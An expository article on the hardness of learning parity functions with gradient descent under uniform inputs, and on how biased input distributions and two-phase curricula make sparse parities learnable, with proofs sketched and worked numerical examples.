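# Curricula and biased input distributions as ways around the hardness of learning parities

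## Parity functions and the hardness result for uniform inputs

A parity function indicates whether an even or odd number of certain bits in a string are 1. Parities are used in error detection and cryptography. They are also a standard test case in learning theory because they are simple to define but can be difficult to learn from examples when the relevant bits are unknown. They are particularly difficult for gradient descent, which trains neural networks by adjusting their weights in small steps to reduce the average error. When the input bits are independent fair coin flips, the computation gradient descent needs grows steeply with the number of relevant bits, and theorems show that this is unavoidable for many forms of the method. The same functions become easy to learn when training includes, or starts with, inputs in which most bits agree. The practical relevance of the hardness theorems,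 including to arguments about which objectives AI systems can learn, therefore depends on their assumptions about the data.

An input x has d coordinates, each representing a bit as −1 if it is set and +1 if it is not. The parity over a set S of coordinates is their product, χ_S(x) = ∏ x_i over all i in S, which is +1 when an even number of these coordinates equal −1, and −1 otherwise. The set S is the *support*. A parity with k coordinates in its support is a *k-parity*, and it is *sparse* when k is small compared with d. *Uniform inputs* have independent coordinates, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The learner receives examples, each an input x with its label y = χ_S(x), and has to work out S, or at least predict the labels of new inputs.

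If d = 3 and the hidden support is {1, 3}, the input (+1, −1, −1) has the label (+1)(−1) = −1. The second coordinate does not affect the label. A learner that guesses {1, 2} gets one of the two coordinates right. Over all eight inputs, its predictions compare with the true labels as follows.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | label x₁x₃ | guess x₁x₂ | agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | + | + | yes |
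| + | + | − | − | + | no |
| + | − | + | + | − | no |
| + | − | − | − | − | yes |
| − | + | + | − | − | yes |
| − | + | − | + | − | no |
| − | − | + | − | + | no |
| − | − | − | + | + | yes |

Four out of eight is chance level, and the same holds in larger cases. For two supports S and S′, the product χ_S(x)χ_S′(x) contains the square of every shared coordinate, and each square is 1. This leaves the product of the coordinates that lie in only one of the supports. These coordinates are independent and have mean zero, so their product averages to zero unless S = S′, in which case no coordinates remain and the average is 1. A learner who has found 19 of the 20 coordinates but got the last one wrong therefore scores 50%, the same as a learner who has found none. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023) write in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* that "all wrong guesses are indistinguishable".

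Any function that reads k − 1 or fewer coordinates is a weighted sum of parities over subsets of those coordinates. χ_S is not one of these parities, so the function has zero correlation with the label. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026) says that parities are hard for neural networks to learn under uniform inputs because success requires identifying all the relevant variables.

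The examples contain enough information to identify the support. There are C(d, k) candidate supports, one for each way to choose k of the d coordinates, and each label gives at most one bit of information about which is correct. For d = 100 and k = 20, the minimum is therefore 69 examples. A learner with unlimited computing time needs only a modest multiple of that number, so the difficulty is in searching through the candidates.

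### The statistical query bound

To prove that a search takes a long time, one has to specify what the algorithm may do. The usual choice is the statistical query (SQ) model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s as a framework for noise-tolerant algorithms (Reyzin 2020, *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*). An SQ learner picks a function q(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and a tolerance t, and an oracle returns some number within t of the average of q over the data, possibly the least helpful one. The learner never sees individual examples. A tolerance of 0.01 corresponds to averaging over roughly 10,000 examples, since the random error of an average of m examples shrinks like 1/√m.

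The lower bound comes from counting how many supports one query can eliminate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) starts with queries that multiply the label by a function of the input, q(x, y) = y·g(x), where g stays between −1 and 1. If the hidden support is S, the true answer is the average of χ_S(x)·g(x), which is the correlation of g with the parity χ_S. Under uniform inputs, the parities behave like perpendicular vectors of length 1. By Parseval's identity, which is Pythagoras' theorem for functions, the squared correlations of g with all the parities add up to the average of g², which is at most 1. So at most 1/t² supports can have a correlation of size t or more. For every other support the oracle may answer 0, so that answer eliminates at most 1/t² candidates. Since there are C(d, k) candidates at the start, the learner needs about C(d, k) × t² queries.

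A general query can use the label in other ways, but a label takes only two values, and so any query splits into two parts:

q(x, y) = ½(q(x, 1) + q(x, −1)) + y · ½(q(x, 1) − q(x, −1)).

The part without y has the same average for every support, and the part with y is a correlation of the kind just counted. This reduction, which Reyzin credits to Bshouty and Feldman, completes the argument for learners that know the input distribution. After half the required number of queries, at least half of all supports still fit every answer the learner has received, so the bound does not depend on one contrived support.

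For d = 100 and t = 0.01, each query eliminates at most 10,000 supports. With k = 5 there are 75,287,520 supports, so about 7,500 queries could be enough, which a computer can handle easily. With k = 20 there are 5.4 × 10²⁰ supports, and the learner needs about 5 × 10¹⁶ queries, which would take about 20 months at a billion queries a second. The bound is proportional to t², so higher precision lowers it quickly, to about five queries at t = 10⁻¹⁰. But estimating an average that precisely takes on the order of 10²⁰ examples, so the learner needs fewer queries but far more data.

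The hardness of parities is an extreme case of a more general theorem, which Blum, Furst, Jackson, Kearns, Mansour and Rudich proved in 1994. If a class contains D functions whose pairwise correlations are at most 1/D, an SQ learner needs at least (Dt² − 1)/2 queries of tolerance t. The parities of all sizes on d coordinates give D = 2^d, the largest value possible.

### From queries to gradient descent

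The bound matters for neural networks because the gradient of the loss is an average over inputs. Suppose a network with output f(x) is trained on the squared loss, the average of (f(x) − y)². The gradient with respect to the weights is twice the average of f(x)∇f(x) minus twice the average of y∇f(x). The hidden support enters only through the second average, which consists of one correlation per weight between the label and a function of the input. One step of gradient descent on the average loss therefore amounts to one statistical query per weight.

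With exact gradients, the tolerance would be zero and the bound would rule nothing out. Theorists therefore analyse *noisy gradient descent*, which clips large gradients and adds a little Gaussian noise at every step. Two Gaussian distributions are almost impossible to tell apart when their centres are much closer together than the width s of the noise, so a label signal far smaller than s has no detectable effect on the weights. In Zhao's calculation, for a network with P weights trained for T steps, oracle answers with a tolerance of order δs/(T√P) reproduce the training run, except with probability δ. If all the correlations are below that tolerance, the oracle can answer zero every time, and the run looks the same whatever the support is.

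Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, prove an explicit version that holds for any architecture and any starting weights, provided that the designer picks them without knowing S. For a randomly drawn target, the accuracy of the trained network is at most

½ + (J/σ) × CP^(1/4).

Here σ is the size of the noise. J, the junk flow, is the learning rate times the size of the average gradient, summed over all steps of a run on random labels. CP, the cross-predictability, is the average squared correlation between two targets drawn at random from the class. For k-parities under uniform inputs, CP equals 1/C(d, k), because two random supports coincide with that probability and parities on different supports are uncorrelated. For d = 100 and k = 20, the fourth root of CP is about 6.6 × 10⁻⁶, so the formula permits perfect accuracy once J/σ passes roughly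 76,000. The theorem is more informative as d grows. If k increases with d (up to half of d, say), no polynomial budget of steps, weights and precision is enough, and Abbe and Sandon conclude that full gradient descent under these limits learns random k-parities only when k stays constant.

The bound assumes limited precision, which depends partly on the batch size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each gradient from a small batch of m examples, which replaces CP in the bound with about 1/m + CP. The bound therefore weakens as batches shrink, and it disappears at one example per step. Abbe and Sandon construct a network and starting weights with which SGD on single examples can carry out any efficient learning algorithm, including one that learns parities. Nobody trains such networks in practice, but because they exist, any proof that parities are hard for SGD must restrict either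 the precision or the network.

The hardness result needs a different assumption when the target is one particular parity rather than a random one. If the support is known, the designer could build the answer into the starting weights. To exclude this, the theory assumes that the initialization treats all input coordinates alike, as independent random weights do. Renaming the coordinates then doesn't change the probability of any training run, so a network that learned one k-parity would learn all of them equally well, which the bound rules out. Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, use such symmetries to derive limits on noisy gradient descent for other targets.

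### Exact algebra, noisy labels and averages

Without label noise, Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, finds the support in polynomial time, so parities are not computationally hard in general. Each coordinate can be written as x_j = (−1)^z_j and the label as y = (−1)^b, where z_j and b are 0 or 1. If c_j is 1 when coordinate j is in the support and 0 otherwise, each example gives one linear equation modulo 2, c₁z₁ + … + c_d z_d = b.

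In the d = 3 case above, the example (+1, −1, −1) with label −1 gives c₂ + c₃ = 1. The examples (−1, +1, −1) and (−1, −1, −1), both with label +1, give c₁ + c₃ = 0 and c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 0. Subtracting the second equation from the third leaves c₂ = 0, so c₃ = 1 and c₁ = 1, and the support is {1, 3}. With 100 coordinates, slightly more than 100 random examples are nearly always enough to determine the support, whatever its size.

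Gaussian elimination fails when each label is flipped with some fixed probability below one half, because it adds equations together and a single wrong label corrupts every sum that includes it. This problem is called *learning parity with noise* (LPN). An algorithm that Blum, Kalai and Wasserman published in 2003 solves it in time 2^(O(d/log d)), which is faster than trying all 2^d supports but far from polynomial. For sparse supports, simple enumeration takes about C(d, k) steps, and *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise* reports that previously known methods take at least C(d, k/2), which is about 1.7 × 10¹³ for d = 100 and k = 20.

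Most researchers believe that no efficient algorithm for LPN exists, but nobody has proved it. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) still assumes that no randomized polynomial-time algorithm recovers a uniformly random secret support with constant probability once d is large. Cryptographers base encryption schemes on the hardness of LPN. Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, call this a foundational assumption and say that whether it can be based on worst-case complexity assumptions is a central open question. Their reduction partly answers that question for noise rates that shrink as the problem grows, assuming that two problems about error-correcting codes are hard at the same time.

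The limit on gradient descent, by contrast, is a theorem, and it holds even when the labels are noiseless. The noise is in the gradient, and Abbe and Sandon point out that it can be exponentially small. Elimination could round away the same amount of noise on the labels. Gradient descent fails because it averages over examples, which discards the exact equation that each one supplies.

People conflate these claims partly because Kearns introduced his model to cope with noise. He proved that any efficient SQ algorithm can be converted into one that tolerates random label flips, so an efficient SQ learner for parities would also solve LPN efficiently. However, a class can be efficiently learnable from noisy labels and still have no efficient SQ learner. Reyzin gives a somewhat artificial example, the parities on the first log d · log log d coordinates, which the algorithm of Blum, Kalai and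 Wasserman learns from noisy labels in polynomial time.

### What gradient descent learns from uniform inputs

Computation of order d^k is impractical for k = 20 but feasible for k = 3. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues used ordinary SGD to train 15 configurations of small networks on parities of 2, 3 or 4 coordinates, with uniform inputs of 10, 20 or 30 coordinates. For every combination of architecture, batch size, loss and initialization, at least one learning rate led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 trials. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of d that depends on k, close to the SQ lower bound, though the exponent increased on larger instances. Accuracy typically stayed near 50% for most of the run and then rose abruptly.

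Barak and colleagues give good reasons to reject the idea that such a curve comes from blind search ending in a lucky hit, although it looks that way. Blind search would sometimes succeed early, but they saw no early success in a million trials. Repeated runs from the same starting weights also finished at similar times, even though the runs used different examples.

Their explanation is easiest to follow for a single neuron that outputs the sum of its inputs when the sum is positive and 0 otherwise, with all weights starting at 1. The gradient for weight i is, up to sign, the average of χ_S(x)·x_i over inputs with a positive sum. Multiplying χ_S by x_i gives a parity of k − 1 coordinates if i is in the support and k + 1 coordinates if it is not. Whether the sum is positive correlates slightly more with the smaller parity, by an amount of order d^(−(k−1)/2) when k is even. For d near 100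 and k = 4, this difference is about 0.001, ignoring factors that depend on k, and detecting it takes around a million examples.

This closely matches the lower bound. At a tolerance of d^(−(k−1)/2), the count C(d, k) × t² falls to about d, again ignoring factors in k, which is the number of correlations in one neuron's gradient. Training amplifies the small difference step by step. The weights move steadily while loss and accuracy don't visibly change, which Barak and colleagues call hidden progress.

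Their theorem for standard two-layer networks needed about d^(k+1) examples. In *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-sparse Parity Problems*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2024) reduced this to about d^(k−1) examples, or d^k scalar queries, which matches the SQ bound up to logarithmic factors. They used a variant of SGD that keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and sets small entries to zero. Their neurons compute the k-th power of a weighted sum, so the designer has to know k in advance. The result therefore shows that the bound is attainable more than it describes ordinary training.

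The symmetry argument no longer applies when the support contains nearly all coordinates. There is only one parity over all d coordinates, so an SQ learner that knows the support has size d already knows the function. Yet neural networks fail to learn this parity in practice. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) explains the failure for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons (which output a weighted sum when it is positive and 0 otherwise), Gaussian starting weights and Gaussian noise in the gradient. Each neuron's gradient depends on the correlation between the parity and a threshold function with random weights. Shoshani and Shamir prove that the square of this correlation averages less than 6·e^(−k/4). The weights therefore move almost as they would in a random walk, and learning anything takes exponentially many steps in k.

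The result applies to any fixed support of sufficient size and does not require an adversarial oracle, but its constants are loose. The average just mentioned is below 10⁻¹⁰ at k = 100 but only below 0.04 at k = 20. If the number of neurons times d times the noise level is 1,000, the main theorem applies only to supports of more than 600 coordinates, although networks already fail on much smaller ones.

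The hardness result depends on the initial weights being Gaussian. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) show in *Learning High-Degree Parities* that a two-layer network learns the full parity perfectly, even in a single gradient step, if each initial first-layer weight is +1 or −1 at random. When the weights w are all ±1, the sum w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d equals d minus twice the number of places where x and w differ, and whether that number is even or odd determines the label, up to a sign that depends only on w. Each neuron's weighted sum therefore encodes this count before training starts. The network still learns the parity if the weights have small Gaussian perturbations, of size up to order 1/d, but not if the perturbations have a large enough constant size. The paper leaves the range in between open. With fully Gaussian weights, it proves that noisy gradient descent on the correlation loss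 (the negative of the average of label times output) does no better than guessing in polynomially many steps, for every support that contains at least half of the coordinates.

Precision, batch size and initialization are conditions on the learner. The SQ bound and the theorems that follow from it also require the inputs to be uniform. The first step of the proof uses this condition, because the product of the coordinates that appear in only one of two parities averages to zero when each coordinate has mean zero. If the coordinates have a nonzero mean, different parities are no longer orthogonal, the count of 1/t² supports per query no longer follows, and coordinates inside the support correlate with the label differently from those outside it.

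## How biased inputs reveal the relevant bits

A learner that could choose its own inputs would quickly find the support of a parity. It would set one coordinate at a time to −1 and the rest to +1, and the label would be −1 exactly when that coordinate is in the support, so d labels would be enough. Biased inputs come close to this by chance. When most coordinates equal +1, few relevant coordinates equal −1 at the same time, so each one that does has a visible effect on the label.

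*Biased inputs* have independent coordinates that each equal +1 with the same probability p, where p differs from ½. Each coordinate then has the mean μ = 2p − 1. Because the coordinates are independent, the product of any j different coordinates averages μ^j, and so the label of a k-parity averages μ^k. Multiplying the label by x_i leaves a product of k − 1 coordinates if i is in the support and k + 1 if it is not. Hence

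average of χ_S(x)·x_i = μ^(k−1) if i is in S, and μ^(k+1) if it is not.

When μ is positive, even an irrelevant coordinate has a positive average product with the label, because both are +1 more often than −1. The covariance corrects for this by subtracting the product of their separate averages, μ^k · μ = μ^(k+1). This makes the covariance μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1) for coordinates in the support and exactly zero for all others. Under uniform inputs μ is 0, so when k is at least 2, the covariance is also zero for coordinates in the support.

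With biased inputs, partly correct guesses also covary with the label. If two k-parities share r coordinates, their covariance is μ^(2k−2r) − μ^(2k). For k = 20 and μ = 0.95, the covariance with the label is 0 for a guess with no correct coordinates, 0.23 for one with 10 correct, and 0.77 for one with 19 correct. Under uniform inputs, all three values would be 0. Because the covariance under biased inputs rises with each correct coordinate, a learner can improve its guess one coordinate at a time.

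### How many examples this takes

For d = 100, k = 20 and μ = 0.95, the average product with the label is 0.377 for relevant coordinates and 0.341 for the others, a gap of about 0.037. The simplest algorithm estimates all 100 averages from the same examples and selects the coordinates above the midpoint. It finds all 20 relevant bits if every estimate is within half the gap, t = 0.0184, of its true value. Hoeffding's inequality says that an average of m independent values of ±1 misses its mean by t or more with probability at most 2·exp(−mt²/2). Adding this up over d coordinates and allowing a 5% chance of failure gives

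m = 2 ln(40d)/t²,

or about 50,000 examples. A learner that knows the target is a parity can then output the parity of the selected coordinates, which is correct on every input, biased or not.

The same calculation for other biases, still with d = 100 and k = 20, gives these numbers:

| mean μ | p | relevant coordinates at −1, on average | gap | examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10¹³ |
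| 0.8 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.0052 | 2.5 million |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.026 | 100,000 |
| 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.5 | 0.037 | 49,000 |
| 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.027 | 91,000 |
| 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.02 | 0.0038 | 4.5 million |

Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, and a better estimator needs far fewer examples. Subtracting μ from each coordinate before multiplying by the label removes most of the random variation, and a normal approximation then puts the number needed at about 3,000 when μ = 0.95. Even without the subtraction, the learner needs only 100 statistical queries with a tolerance of 0.018, while the SQ lower bound for uniform inputs is about 5 × 10¹⁶ queries at a tolerance of 0.01.

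The best bias follows from calculus. The derivative of μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1) is μ^(k−2) × [(k − 1) − (k + 1)μ²], which is zero when

μ² = (k − 1)/(k + 1).

For k = 20 this gives μ = 0.951. For large k, the solution is close to μ = 1 − 1/k, or p = 1 − 1/(2k), so the average number of relevant coordinates equal to −1 is about 0.5. With p = 0.975 and k = 20, the label is −1 for 32% of inputs, and in 96% of those cases exactly one relevant coordinate is −1. With p = 0.75, about five relevant coordinates are −1 on average, and the label is almost equally likely to be 1 or −1. With p = 0.999, the label is informative whenever it is −1, but it is −1 for only 2% of inputs.

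At the best bias, the gap is roughly 0.74/(k + 1), and the number of examples needed grows like k² log d. With a constant bias, the factor μ^(k−1) shrinks exponentially in k. At μ = 0.5, each additional relevant bit halves the gap and quadruples the number of examples. Cornacchia and Mossel's training method likewise requires computation polynomial in k when 1 − p is of order 1/k, but exponential in k when p is a constant. They also tested different biases on 10-parities over 100 coordinates, training a network first on biased and then on uniform inputs. Training was fastest with p close to 0 or 1, but took more than 100,000 steps with p near ½ and at the extremes of 0.001 and 0.999. The formula gives an optimum of p = 0.95 for k = 10, or 0.05 by symmetry.

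The designer doesn't need to know k. In *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning*, Medvedev, Attias and colleagues (2026) set p to 1 − 1/d, which keeps the gap at order 1/d or more for supports of every size. Their algorithm places its threshold halfway between the smallest and largest estimates, and they prove that about d² log d examples are enough. In the table, this choice corresponds to μ = 0.98 and requires about twice as many examples as the best bias. Half of their training inputs are uniform, which halves the gap and quadruples the number of examples required.

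Gradient descent can compute these averages in its first step. In one of Cornacchia and Mossel's proofs, all N neurons start with input weights of zero, an output weight of 1/(2N), and thresholds that keep them in their linear range. The gradient for input weight i is then −μ^(k−1)/(2N) if i is in the support and −μ^(k+1)/(2N) if it is not. These are the two averages derived above, up to a common factor, so one step on a large enough batch of biased inputs gives the relevant coordinates larger weights.

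### Random label noise

If each label has an independent probability η of being wrong, noise multiplies the label by a factor that averages 1 − 2η. Every average product, and hence the gap, shrinks by the same factor. The number of examples needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)², from the 49,000 above to about 77,000 at η = 0.1 and 1.2 million at η = 0.4. This tolerance of noise doesn't contradict the presumed hardness of learning parity with noise, which concerns uniform inputs.

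The label errors have to be independent of the input. At μ = 0.95, an adversary can reduce a relevant coordinate's covariance with the label to zero by flipping about 1% of all labels, choosing inputs where that coordinate and the label are both −1.

### The parity as a staircase

The covariances show that single coordinates carry a signal. To see the rest of what a bias adds, one can write each coordinate as its mean plus a centred part, x_i = μ + z_i, where z_i has mean zero. For k = 2 the parity becomes

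x₁x₂ = μ² + μz₁ + μz₂ + z₁z₂.

In general, the expansion has one term for each subset T of the support, equal to μ^(k−|T|) times the product of the z_i in T. These terms are uncorrelated. Under uniform inputs, μ = 0, so only the product of all k coordinates remains. A bias adds terms of every lower degree.

After rescaling every z_i to variance 1, the squared coefficients add up to 1, and the share of the degree-j terms is the probability of j successes in k trials with success probability 1 − μ². For k = 20 and μ = 0.95, the success probability is 0.0975, so the first-degree terms make up 28% of the total, and all terms up to degree 3, including the constant, make up 88%. At μ = 0.5, the average degree is 15, and the first-degree terms make up only 5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the total.

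A target with this kind of structure is a *staircase*. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) define it for uniform inputs in *The staircase property*: whenever the target contains a product of two or more coordinates, it must also contain that product with exactly one coordinate removed. Their standard example is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + …, up to the product of k coordinates. With 30 input coordinates and k = 10, they trained the same five-layer network with the same settings on this sum and on its last term alone. The network learned the sum almost perfectly but made no progress on the last term alone. During training on the sum, the terms appeared in the network's output in order of increasing degree.

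In the expansion of a biased parity, every subset of the support has a nonzero coefficient, so removing one coordinate from any term gives another term. According to Medvedev and colleagues, biased training inputs help because the shift turns the parity into a staircase. Gradient descent first learns the first-degree terms, which gives the relevant coordinates larger weights. The remaining problem is much simpler than the original search, because the label depends only on how many relevant coordinates equal −1, and that count has only k + 1 possible values.

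This account is hard to prove for ordinary training. Abbe and colleagues prove that a suitable network learns staircases in time polynomial in the number of terms, if it is trained one neuron at a time. A k-parity on biased inputs has 2^k terms, about a million for k = 20, so a guarantee of this type is useful mainly for small k. They do list sparse parities on biased inputs as a special case of a broader class of hierarchical functions. Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025), in *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, show that random biases typically produce first-degree terms for every relevant coordinate of a sparse Boolean function, not just of a parity.

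### Distributions built from the support

The distribution of biased inputs doesn't depend on the support S, so the inputs carry no information about S without labels, and the bias can be chosen without knowing S. An earlier paper, *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020), relied on inputs that do depend on S, for k-parities with odd k ≥ 3. Half of its inputs are uniform. In the other half, the relevant coordinates are either all +1 or all −1, with equal probability, and the irrelevant coordinates are uniform.

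In this second half, the label is the product of an odd number of identical values, so it equals each relevant coordinate. For relevant coordinates, the average product with the label is therefore 1 in this half and 0 in the uniform half, or ½ overall. For irrelevant coordinates it is 0. The gap of ½ doesn't shrink as k grows, and by the Hoeffding calculation about 270 examples are enough for d = 100. (With an even k, the label would be +1 throughout the second half, and single coordinates would have no correlation with it.)

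The relevant coordinates can be identified from the inputs alone, without labels. Two relevant coordinates agree in 75% of inputs, and any other pair agrees in 50%. With 100 coordinates there are 4,950 pairs, and about 400 unlabelled inputs are enough to distinguish the relevant pairs from the rest. The same method works for even k. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (Yin, Banerjee and Singh, 2025) uses the same family of distributions, with an adjustable share of uniform inputs, and describes them as "leaking" information about the relevant bits. It proves that a one-layer transformer can learn the parity in a single gradient step from slightly more than d² examples. The transformer's gradient contains products of the label with pairs of coordinates. For even k, these products average 1 minus the uniform share when both coordinates are relevant.

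Daniely and Malach wanted to show that neural networks can learn functions that linear methods cannot. The uniform half of their distribution makes the parities hard for linear methods, because any linear classifier on a fixed set of features needs exponentially many features or exponentially large weights to approximate every such parity on it. The first gradient step moves some neurons in their network's single hidden layer close to a function of the sum of the relevant coordinates, and the output layer then learns to combine these neurons into the parity. *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022) points out that the neurons need no further improvement after this step, and that more general data may not help as much.

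The guarantee applies only to enormous problems. With q pairs of neurons, the error bound includes the terms k⁸/√q and qk/√d. Ignoring constants, both are below 1 only if q exceeds k¹⁶ and d exceeds k³⁴, which for k = 3 means about 43 million pairs of neurons and 1.7 × 10¹⁶ coordinates. Daniely and Malach also trained a network with 512 hidden neurons to tell whether the sum of three handwritten digits is odd or even. It reached almost 80% accuracy, while linear models barely beat chance. But all three digits matter in this task, so the experiment tests whether the network can compute a nonlinear function without testing whether it can find a hidden support.

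Learning can become trivial if the training distribution may depend on the target. Medvedev and colleagues write a description of the target as a string of bits and assign one input to each bit. Inputs that stand for a 1 occur one and a half times as often as inputs that stand for a 0, so a learner can decode the description by counting how often each input appears, without using the labels. Every function that a small circuit can compute is learnable in this way, and specially constructed networks can do the decoding by gradient descent. Medvedev and colleagues call this "a form of 'cheating'". Daniely and Malach's network does learn from its labels, but anyone producing its training inputs would already have to know the support.

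Medvedev and colleagues therefore also define a stricter standard, under which the training distribution may depend on the class of possible targets and on the test inputs, but not on the particular target. Biased inputs meet this standard, unlike Daniely and Malach's distribution.

Malach, Kamath and colleagues (2021) had already used support-blind inputs in *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels*. In their training data, a fraction α of the inputs has independent coordinates with mean ½, and the rest are uniform. Their model has one trainable weight per coordinate. It uses these weights both in a linear predictor and in a fixed module that multiplies together all coordinates whose weights are at least 3/d. The weights start at zero, where only the linear predictor is active. With exact gradients, one step of the right size moves the relevant weights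 to 4/d and the others to 1/d. A gradient error of up to α/2^k changes each weight by at most 1/d, so the relevant weights still reach at least 3/d and the others stay at or below 2/d. After this step, the module outputs the correct parity for every input.

Because the bias is constant, the required precision becomes exponentially finer as k grows, so the result is efficient only for k up to about log d. The module also makes the task much easier, since gradient descent has to find the support but not learn how to compute a parity. To test a more natural model, Malach and colleagues trained an ordinary two-layer network with 128 hidden neurons on 7-parities of 128 coordinates. It learned them when the data included biased inputs. At k = 7, a mean of ½ still gives a gap of 0.012 on the biased inputs, about 8,000 times the gap at k = 20.

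Malach and colleagues compared gradient descent with kernel methods, which are linear in a fixed set of features, and tested their models on the same mixture of inputs they used for training. They didn't ask whether a network trained only on biased inputs would also predict the labels of uniform inputs. A standard network generally doesn't, even though the biased inputs are enough to identify the support.

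## Training on biased inputs first, then on uniform inputs

To predict a parity on uniform inputs, a network has to find the support and compute the right function of its bits. Biased inputs are enough to find the support, but they leave the function largely undetermined. With p = 39/40 and d = 100, an input has 2.5 coordinates equal to −1 on average, compared with 50 for a uniform input. A network can therefore reach zero training loss on biased inputs and still be at chance on uniform ones. Cornacchia and Mossel avoid this by switching from biased to uniform inputs during training.

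### Why biased inputs don't determine the function

Suppose a network has already found the 20 relevant coordinates of a 20-parity. The label then depends only on the number s of these coordinates that equal −1. It is +1 if s is even and −1 if s is odd. Under uniform inputs, s lies between 6 and 14 in 96% of cases. With p = 39/40, it is almost always 3 or less. The table compares the two distributions. Its last column contains the values of a polynomial that matches the label for s = 0 to 3,

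f₃(s) = 1 − 2s + 4·C(s, 2) − 8·C(s, 3).

| s | share of biased inputs | share of uniform inputs | label | f₃(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.3% | 0.0001% | +1 | 1 |
| 1 | 30.9% | 0.002% | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 7.5% | 0.02% | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.2% | 0.1% | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 0.5% | +1 | −15 |
| 10 | almost 0 | 17.6% | +1 | −799 |
| 11 | almost 0 | 16.0% | −1 | −1,121 |

The sign of f₃ is the correct label for 99.9% of biased inputs. But f₃ is negative for every s above 2, so on uniform inputs it predicts −1 nearly every time and is right in only 50.02% of cases, even though it uses exactly the right 20 coordinates. More biased data would help only a little, because 87% of uniform inputs have an s of 8 or more, and ten million biased examples would most likely include no such input.

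The polynomial is one case of a general result in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024). For any r, exactly one polynomial of degree at most r in the coordinates agrees with the parity on all inputs with at most r coordinates equal to −1. When r is smaller than k, this polynomial's mean squared error on uniform inputs is at least C(k − 1, r)², which is about 940,000 for k = 20 and r = 3.

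A learner that considers only parities can rule out f₃ immediately. An ordinary network isn't restricted in this way, and gradient descent tends to favour low-degree functions. Abbe and colleagues prove that very wide random features models, which train only their output weights, converge to the lowest-degree function that fits the data, if the target depends on few coordinates and the activation function is suitable. In their experiments, Transformers do much the same, while ordinary multilayer networks learn a mixture of the low-degree function and the true one.

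In one of these experiments, the target was the parity over all 15 coordinates, so there was no hidden support. The training set contained every input with at most r coordinates equal to −1, for several values of r between 6 and 15. As r decreased, the trained network contained less of the full parity and relied more on lower-degree terms.

The same failure occurs with biased inputs. Medvedev and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 1,024 hidden neurons for a million steps on a 25-parity over 50 coordinates, with slightly noisy labels. When all training inputs had p = 0.98, the network didn't generalise to uniform inputs.

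### Recovering the support in one step

In Cornacchia and Mossel's model, a curriculum is a fixed number of training phases, each with its own input bias p. They prove that two phases are enough to learn parities, the first with p close to 1 and the second with p = ½. They measure the final error on uniform inputs. In the proofs, the first phase trains only the first layer of a two-layer network for a single step, and the second phase trains only the output layer.

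The simpler of their two proofs uses an unusual loss function. The common hinge loss is max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), which is zero once the output f(x) has the same sign as the label y and a size of at least 1. The *covariance loss* first subtracts the averages:

L_cov = max(0, 1 − (y − ȳ)(f(x) − f̄)).

Here ȳ is the average label and f̄ is the average output, both over the current input distribution. The training algorithm estimates them from the batch.

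*Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) uses a version of the loss without f̄. This version equals the hinge loss times 1 − yȳ, where ȳ is the average label. For k = 20 and μ = 0.95, ȳ is 0.36, so the factor is 0.64 for examples labelled +1 and 1.36 for examples labelled −1. Since 68% of the labels are +1, both classes have the same total weight. Under uniform inputs, ȳ is zero and the loss is the ordinary hinge loss.

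Cornacchia and Mossel's proof starts with N hidden ReLU neurons whose input weights are all zero and whose output weights are all 1/(16N). Each neuron also adds a constant to its weighted sum, drawn at random from 2/k, 4/k, …, 2(k + 1)/k. Every neuron is therefore active on every input, and the network's output is less than ¼, which keeps all examples on the sloping part of the loss. The gradient for an input weight is then −1/(16N) times the covariance between its coordinate and the label. This covariance is μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1) for relevant coordinates and zero for the others.

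With a learning rate of 16N/(k(μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1))), one step on a large biased batch moves every relevant weight to 1/k and leaves the others at zero, apart from sampling error. The algorithm then lowers all the constants by 1. A neuron that started with the constant 2(i + 1)/k now computes

max(0, 2(i + 1 − s)/k),

where s is again the number of relevant coordinates equal to −1. This neuron is active exactly when s is at most i. If all k + 1 constants occur among the neurons, a weighted sum of the neurons can produce any function of s, including the parity.

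For k = 2, the three kinds of neurons compute max(0, 1 − s), max(0, 2 − s) and max(0, 3 − s). With output weights 4, −3 and 1, the network outputs 4 − 6 + 3 = 1 for s = 0, −3 + 2 = −1 for s = 1, and 1 for s = 2, which are the values of x₁x₂.

Phase two has to find such output weights. The hidden neurons no longer change, so the output is linear in the remaining weights and the loss is convex. A standard theorem then guarantees that SGD reaches a loss within O(1/√T) of the minimum after T steps. The uniform inputs in this phase have typical values of s, which the biased inputs lacked.

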